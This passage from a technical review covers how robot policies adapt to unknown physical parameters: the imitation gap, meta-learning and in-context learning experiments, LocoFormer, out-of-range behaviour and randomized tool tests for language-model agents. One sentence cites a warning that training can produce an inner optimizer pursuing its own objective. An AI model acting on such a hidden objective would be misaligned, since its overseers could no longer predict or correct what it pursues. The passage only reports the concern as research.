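Whether parameters are identifiable also depends on what the robot does. If it pushed both boxes with the same extra force, the lighter one would speed up four times as fast. The robot could tell them apart this way only if its policy made that push.

An estimate can also be useful when it is wrong. Yu and colleagues tested their design on a cart that had to swing up a pole longer and heavier than any in training. The policy did much better with estimated parameters than with the true ones. They suggest that the changing estimates in effect switched the policy between behaviours it had learned for other poles. If so, the second network was acting as part of the controller rather than measuring the pole.

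### What the teacher never had to learn

A teacher policy that is given a block's friction has no reason to test how slippery the block is. A student policy that copies this teacher may therefore never learn to gather information, even if it needs to, and may not learn to hedge before it has that information. Researchers call the resulting loss in performance the imitation gap.

Suppose half the blocks are slippery, and the teacher grips those with 10 newtons and the rough ones with 4. Before first contact, the student's observations don't show which kind of block it has. If it is trained to minimize the squared difference from the teacher's grip, it will use 7 newtons and drop the slippery blocks. A policy trained on reward would start with 10, because dropping a block loses much more reward than gripping it too firmly. RMA's student averages codes instead of grips, but the policy then acts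 as if the average code described a real block.

In the ten-step task from earlier, a student that copies the oracle never plays the cautious action C, so it starts by guessing between A and B. If a wrong guess loses only one step's reward, the student averages 9.5, like the best policy with memory. If a wrong guess ends the episode, the student averages 5, while playing C throughout would earn 7. If C also reveals the environment, the best policy plays C once and earns 9.7, but the student still averages 5 because the oracle never played C.

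Training the student on its own mistakes doesn't solve this. In RMA, this training teaches φ to recognize the environment from clumsy movements as well as good ones, but the policy stays fixed and gets no reward for movements that reveal the environment. SPARC's teacher learns from the student's experience, but it still chooses its actions with full knowledge of the environment.

During training in Iannotta and colleagues' experiments, the identifying network received evidence from earlier episodes in the same environment, so the policy had little to gain from collecting evidence itself. But on the real robot, each episode started without any earlier evidence. In their pendulum tests, networks that used more past transitions tended to do slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to the longer wait for enough evidence.

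Wang and colleagues suspect a similar problem with the block. Without photographs, the estimate starts near the middle of the training range, and they think the first few pushes put the block in situations that didn't occur in the policy's training. In one run of the combined system, the estimate took about 40 seconds to approach the true value. It became uncertain again after contact ended, because the networks use only the last ten observations. These results are consistent with the imitation gap, but they don't separate its effect from that of ordinary estimation errors.

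One remedy is to expose the policy to uncertainty during training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a policy with random errors in the centre-of-mass estimate. It succeeded in 9 of 12 trials whether the estimate was accurate or 2 cm off, but in only 4 of 12 when it was 8 cm off. Their combined system still succeeded in 10 of 12 when its initial guess was 8 cm off, because the guess was given a large uncertainty and the system could correct it using the history.

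A policy could also receive the uncertainty as an input, which would let it grip firmly while the estimate is poor and loosen its grip as the estimate improves. To learn to probe, it must also train on the reward of whole episodes in which its actions determine what it finds out.

### Matching the design to the task

Explicit estimates work best when a few identifiable quantities matter and someone else can use or supply the values. In the sorting task, the object's weight determines where it belongs, so the robot has to estimate it in some form. For the T-block, the estimate was in centimetres, so the robot's experience could be combined with a guess from photographs, which a learned code would not have allowed. An engineer can also compare an explicit estimate with a measurement when the robot behaves strangely.

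A compressed code suits tasks such as walking, where many parameters affect the motion together and ordinary behaviour keeps revealing their effect. Each step gives the robot information about the ground and its motors, so it doesn't need to probe, and half a second of history can be enough. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the environment also changed about once a second on average, which favours a short memory. When pushing an object, the robot often loses contact with it, and the same method gave no advantage over hedging.

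Purely implicit identification is most likely to work when training is plentiful and the policy needs to balance caution against learning about the system it controls. The racing policy that took a history as direct input came closest to the oracle on familiar cars. Training on reward also works when designers can't describe the variation in a few numbers, as with the random networks that disturbed OpenAI's simulated hand. *LocoFormer* (Liu et al.) takes this approach furthest, with a long memory shared across many robot bodies.

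The evidence doesn't favour one design for every task. Kumar and colleagues report that feeding the history directly to their walking policy gave unnatural gaits and poor performance, though they give no figures. But on the racing tracks, the same basic approach beat RMA for every familiar set of cars. The experiments differed in amount of training, network size and learning algorithm, and any of these could determine whether a policy learns to use its memory without a teacher.

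## Does more varied training produce more adaptation, and does it hold outside the training range?

OpenAI expected that sufficiently varied training would turn a policy with memory into one that learns while it runs. Research on meta-learning, or learning to learn, explains how this could happen and tests the idea on problems small enough to solve exactly.

### A learning procedure inside a fixed network

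At every step, a recurrent network takes an input x and its previous internal state s, and computes an output y and a new state. With weights w, these are two functions:

$$y_t=f_w(x_t,s_{t-1}),\qquad s_t=g_w(x_t,s_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the weights w over many episodes. Afterwards w stays fixed, but the state s keeps changing, and the rule g that updates s can itself be a learning algorithm. For example, in a two-armed bandit, a network chooses between two slot machines with unknown payout rates. It can count each machine's wins and losses in s and use those counts to choose, so it learns which machine is better without changing its weights.

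A network can learn the counting without anyone programming it. If the input includes the last action and its reward, and training aims to maximize total reward over the episode, networks that keep useful counts do better. In 2016, Duan, Schulman and colleagues applied this idea to deep reinforcement learning with RL², the method that Packer and colleagues later tested. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues did so the same year in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*.

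If a policy adapts, its performance should improve as information about the task accumulates in the context, which *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls in-context improvement. There is no reason to expect this improvement from a policy that only hedges.

### Trained networks against the exact optimum

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether training finds the best such algorithm. They used ten prediction tasks, such as forecasting tosses of a biased coin, and four bandit tasks. All are simple enough that the optimal behaviour, which updates a belief by Bayes' rule, can be computed. Each 20-step episode had new hidden parameters, much as in domain randomization.

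The trained LSTMs' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones, and in the bandit tasks the networks earned practically the optimal reward. Training runs that started from different random weights converged on the same behaviour. In the examples shown, the networks also kept working for 30 steps, although they were trained on only 20.

Mikulik and colleagues then compared the internal workings of the LSTM and the optimal agent by training a separate network to translate each LSTM state into a state of the optimal agent. From the translated state, the optimal agent produced the same output as the LSTM. Translating in the other direction worked less well, probably because the LSTM stores more than it needs. For example, the optimal predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, since only the counts matter, but the LSTM may be in two different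 states.

In a control on the bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues found that the states of untrained LSTMs were often about as easy to translate as those of trained ones. They suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own state and so records everything by accident. A probe that reads the cube's size from the Rubik's cube hand's trained LSTM would therefore be more informative if compared with a probe on an untrained one.

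The NeurIPS meta-reviewer recommended accepting Mikulik and colleagues' 2020 paper but doubted that tasks with exact solutions resemble problems of real significance. Mikulik and colleagues limit their claim to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges on it. Training often doesn't converge on the optimal policy for robots, and it didn't for the recurrent networks in Packer and colleagues' tests.

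### From memorized tasks to a general method

A network trained on a limited set of tasks can also memorize them. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) describes transitions, as the number of training tasks or the size of the network changes, between memorizing tasks, identifying which known task the network faces, and learning a method that also works on new tasks.

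Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, located the change more precisely. They trained transformers on linear regression tasks, each defined by a hidden list of eight weights **w**. The network was given up to 16 examples of inputs **x** with results y = **w**·**x** + noise, and had to predict the result for each new input. They varied the number of training tasks M and compared the network with two ideal predictors.

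The memorizing predictor assumes that the task is one of the M training tasks. It averages their weights, giving each task a share p that depends on how well it fits the examples so far:

$$\hat{\mathbf w}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,\mathbf w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-\mathbf w^{(i)}\!\cdot\mathbf x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. The generalizing predictor allows for every possible task. It is ridge regression, which computes the weights from the examples alone, with X holding the inputs and **y** the results:

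$$\hat{\mathbf w}=(X^{\mathsf T}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}\mathbf y$$

A version with one weight shows how differently they treat a new task. Suppose the training tasks had only the weights 1 and 3, and the new task has a weight of 2.2. All inputs are 1, σ² is 0.25, and the results happen to average 2.2.

| Examples seen | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
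| 1 | 2.66 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.15 |

The memorizing predictor gives weight only to its two tasks, 1 and 3. Its prediction starts at their average, which is close to the truth, then gets worse with every example because the evidence favours 3 over 1 and moves the prediction toward 3.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers of Raventós and colleagues behaved like the memorizing predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Training on more examples of the same tasks pushed them towards memorizing if the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and towards ridge regression if it was above.

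Larger networks needed more tasks to reach the threshold. This supports one part of OpenAI's variety hypothesis, that a network with too little capacity to memorize its environments has to learn something general.

Raventós and colleagues call in-context learning potentially harmful because nobody builds the learning algorithm into the network. They cite Hubinger and colleagues, who warned in 2019 that training can produce an inner optimizer with its own objective. The regression experiments show that the network learns a procedure for estimating weights, but they do not test for such an objective.

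### Is there a real threshold?

Later work found that the result also depends on training time. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on three problems, including the regression task. At intermediate levels of variety, the networks first generalized, then switched to memorizing with more training on the same tasks. The researchers explain that memorizing fits the training data better but is more complex, so a network adopts it only after seeing enough data for the better fit to outweigh the added complexity.

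The time until a network starts memorizing grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. An apparent threshold could therefore be the point where memorizing takes longer than the training run. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that there is a real threshold of task variety, above which the network never switches to memorizing. Its evidence is that the time to memorize appears to grow without bound as variety approaches that threshold.

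*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports the same contrast. Test loss on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks, but falls throughout when there are many.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) describes an earlier stage of training, in which models learn the average of the training tasks, the regression equivalent of a hedge. They then approximate a general solution and finally memorize the tasks. If robot policies go through the same stages, a policy may hedge because its training stopped too soon.

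### What changes with physical parameters

Most domain randomization avoids the problem of repeated tasks because the simulator draws new values from a continuous range for every episode. The policy therefore gains nothing by memorizing individual environments, and the best solution for training also works in any other environment drawn from that range.

Some experiments train on a fixed set of environments. Iannotta and colleagues trained their pendulum policies on only seven lengths, spread between 0.1 and 2 times the standard length. With these seven environments, their best adaptive policy recovered 89 per cent of the oracle's advantage on other lengths from the same range, whereas the regression networks needed more than 16,000.

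One reason is that a pendulum slightly longer than one seen in training needs nearly the same control. The sampling method placed one training length in each seventh of the range, so every test length was within 0.27 standard lengths of a training length. A policy could do well by treating each pendulum as the closest one from training. The test therefore can't show whether the policy memorized the training pendulums or learned a general method, though the difference may hardly matter for a single parameter with a smooth effect.

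The number of training environments matters more when many parameters vary. At seven values per parameter, two parameters need 49 environments, three need 343 and eight need about 5.8 million. Raventós and colleagues found that the number of training tasks needed for generalization rises with the number of weights in the regression task, and *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* also reports that larger problems need more varied training. But the networks generalized on eight-weight regression after training on far fewer than 5.8 million tasks, because one formula solves all of them. It is unclear whether a robot hand's possible environments have so much in common.

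Two more differences between reinforcement learning and regression make hedging more likely in robots than in the regression experiments. The regression network receives informative examples whatever it predicts, while a robot may have to act in a particular way to find out how slippery a block is. Squared error also penalizes every imprecise prediction, whereas a robot that turns a block slowly and safely may still count as successful.

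Evidence from reinforcement learning itself is mixed. *Vintix* (2025) reports on a model trained on 87 control tasks to improve by trial and error within its context. On tasks absent from training, the model reached 47 per cent of expert performance at unlocking a door and 31 per cent at pushing another door open with robot hands. It was no better than random at picking objects from a bin, and worse than random at a task with a kettle. The paper describes 87 tasks as few for this kind of research.

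*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) finds that a small amount of variety helps agents on a sequence of new task distributions, but a large amount hinders them. The agents appear to keep training on each new distribution, which changes their weights, so the result provides little evidence about adaptation within an episode.

### Robots with long memories

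Liu and colleagues at Skild AI trained *LocoFormer*, a walking policy with a long memory, on about 100,000 randomly generated robots. The robots had two or four legs, some had wheels, and their physical parameters varied over much wider ranges than usual. None of the robots copied a commercial model.

The policy is a Transformer-XL, a network that processes its history in segments and keeps results from earlier ones. It has six layers and uses segments of 128 steps, so it can draw on information from at most 896 steps back, or about 18 seconds. Most earlier walking policies used a few hundred milliseconds of history.

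Training followed the RL² idea. The robot could fall and start again several times while keeping its memory, and the objective was the total reward over all these trials. An early fall therefore lowered the total only a little if the policy learned from it how to stay upright in later trials.

Liu and colleagues then tested the policy in simulation on ten real robot designs that it had never trained on, with 1,000 randomized environments for each. The score is the distance covered towards a target, scaled from 0 to 1. The hardest design for the policy without prior experience was TRON1, which walks on two legs without ankles.

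| Policy | Average of ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist trained on that robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LocoFormer after 5 seconds of experience | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer without prior experience | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Transformer given the robot's description, 1.3-second memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| GRU, a recurrent network | 0.37 | 0.03 |

After five seconds of experience on TRON1, LocoFormer had closed about 70 per cent of the gap to the specialist. This is cleaner evidence of adaptation than the Rubik's cube hand's decreasing flip times, because only LocoFormer's memory carries over to a new trial. In one simulated run, TRON1 fell in the early trials and walked steadily by the fourth.

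The GRU policy had memory and trained on the same robots under the same conditions, but it mostly failed. Varied training and memory are therefore not enough if the network can't make use of them. Liu and colleagues varied the network's type and size and the computing power, but did not train the same network on fewer kinds of robots. Their results show that adaptation can emerge from very varied training, but not how much of it the variety caused.

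The paper reports tests on real robots with several changes that the training had not included. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight and walked on three legs after two to three seconds. A robot with its lower legs cut off stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before swinging its thighs widely enough to move. When the researchers locked the wheels of a rolling robot, it started walking, and it rolled again once they released the wheels. A two-legged robot with no ankle motors fell on its first trial and walked stably on its third.

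A single compromise gait is unlikely to produce these changes, although some of the quick ones could be reactions to current sensor readings. The improvement across falls is harder to explain without memory. But Liu and colleagues give no success rates for the real robots, and they chose which cases to show.

Another control would be to give the policy the wrong memories, as in the transplant test for the Rubik's cube hand. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends testing the same trained policy with matching context, mismatched context and no context, and reporting when the memory is reset. LocoFormer's results cover matching context and no context, but not memories of a different robot.

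A policy given a long history can also learn the less useful strategy of copying its recent actions. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for robot arms that receives observations and actions from earlier in the same episode. Because the next actions resemble the most recent ones, the model could achieve a low training error by copying. To prevent this, its developers sampled pieces from the whole episode, which made the model rely on how the robot generally behaves.

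*RoboTTT* (2026) reports 83 per cent success under external disturbances for a long-context policy, compared with 53 per cent for the best short-context policy. Some of the long-context policy's weights continue to train while the robot works. The longer context also helps it keep track of its place in tasks that last several minutes, which does not itself require estimating the physics.

### When reality lies outside the range

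Suppose a policy is trained to push boxes that resist with 1 to 3 newtons, and the best push matches the resistance. A hedging policy always pushes with 2 newtons, while an adaptive policy estimates the resistance from how the box moves. But the adaptive policy's estimates always stay within the training range.

If a real box resists with 4 newtons, the adaptive policy acts as if the resistance were 3, the closest value in its training range, while the hedging policy acts as if it were 2, the middle of the range. Adapting does less harm because 3 is closer to the true value.

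Suppose the real box resists with 2 newtons, but the camera lags in a way the simulator didn't model. The box seems to respond late, so the adaptive policy estimates that it is heavy and pushes with 3 newtons. The hedging policy pushes with exactly the right force. Adaptation is risky here because the unmodelled lag distorts the evidence the policy adapts to.

Even an accurate estimate helps only if the policy has learned how to use it. In Grooten and colleagues' racing tests on the Grand Valley track, the oracle finished laps with fewer of the unusual cars than the memoryless policy. SPARC, their adaptive design, finished laps with more of them than the memoryless policy, so adaptive policies are not always more fragile.

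LocoFormer gives the most encouraging result for adaptation. Its authors, Liu and colleagues, doubled the width of the training randomization ranges and measured how long simulated robots stayed up during a six-second test. For all four body types, the robots lasted longer if the policy had more time to adapt beforehand. Policies with short memories stopped improving after a few hundred milliseconds. This shows that experience remains useful outside the training range, but the comparison doesn't include a memoryless policy trained on the same robots. Such a policy's performance might have dropped less when the ranges doubled.

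Iannotta and colleagues include a memoryless baseline, but they test mostly inside the training range. The pendulum tests use the same limits as training. In the first pushing experiment on the real robot, the boxes weighed 283 to 824 grams, within the 100 to 1,000 grams covered in training. The real robot differed from the simulator in other ways, but nobody controlled the size of those differences.

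The range of environments that training must cover is a separate question from how many it includes. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) studies this range by training transformers on linear functions whose weights form a direction in space. The training directions came from a limited region, its size measured by an angle. Once that angle reached about 120 degrees, the transformers also handled directions outside the region. Making the networks deeper did not change this threshold.

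That result suggests why widening the training range might help more than sampling it more densely. But linear functions follow the same rule in every direction, so a method learned on one side of the sphere remains correct on the other. Friction has no such symmetry. On a very slippery surface, a robot may need a way of walking that none of its training environments required. It would then have no suitable behaviour to select, even if it inferred the friction perfectly.

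### Randomized tools for language-model agents

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, apply domain randomization to language models that call software tools, for example to look up a record. Their benchmark takes 199 single-turn requests and changes them in 22 ways, each based on a documented failure. The changes fall into four groups:

- Observation: typing errors and rephrased requests or descriptions.
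- Action: additional tools that duplicate or resemble the right one.
- Reward: misleading names and information about a tool's cost or speed.
- Transition: an error, such as a timeout, in response to the first tool call.

Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 examples with changes from the first three groups. They left out runtime errors to test whether the training would transfer to them. The table gives accuracy on unchanged requests and the percentage points lost under each kind of change.

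| | Before tool training | Trained on clean examples | Trained on randomized examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unchanged requests | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Loss, observation | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Loss, action | 19.5 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Loss, reward | 44.6 | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Loss, transition | 23.7 | 31.5 | 23.1 |

Randomization reduced the loss from misleading information by about 26 per cent and the loss from runtime errors by about 27 per cent, compared with clean training. Zhou and colleagues call the second result their most surprising finding, because the model had never trained on such errors.

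The transfer is less surprising given the left-hand column, which shows the model before any tool training. Runtime errors lowered its accuracy by 23.7 points, almost the same as after randomized training, while clean training increased the drop to 31.5 points. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore come from avoiding the damage that clean training does. Randomized training did still raise accuracy after an error slightly, from about 37 per cent in the original model to 41 per cent.

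Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to "a more persistent retry policy". After runtime errors, the model tried again more often, and many of the additional attempts succeeded. Failures with no further tool call fell from 380 to about 240, while failures with a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462.

This persistence could be a hedge. A model that always tries again will do better after a timeout without learning anything about the service. The scoring also gives it no reason to distinguish the errors, because retrying with the correct tool earns full credit after any of the six kinds. On a real service, retrying may work after a timeout but won't help when a password is missing.

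The test gives the model little chance to adapt. The error appears in the model's context, the model gets one turn to recover, and the test ends. No hidden property persists long enough for the model to infer it over several attempts and use it later. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only single-turn requests.

We would need longer sessions to tell the two explanations apart. For example, an experimenter could give the agent two equivalent tools and pick one at random at the start of each session to fail on most calls throughout. An adaptive agent should come to prefer the reliable tool, while a persistent one would keep retrying whichever it had picked. The adaptive agent's preference should reverse if its record of earlier calls is replaced with one from a session where the other tool was unreliable.

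*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) uses training closer to this. Its method, ORBIT, gives a language model several episodes at the same task and trains it to maximize the total reward across them, as in RL². The training tasks include Minesweeper and Blackjack. The test tasks include Mastermind and mazes, which have quite different rules and best strategies. A fixed habit such as retrying would not help an agent much in Mastermind, because each guess has to use the answers to earlier ones.
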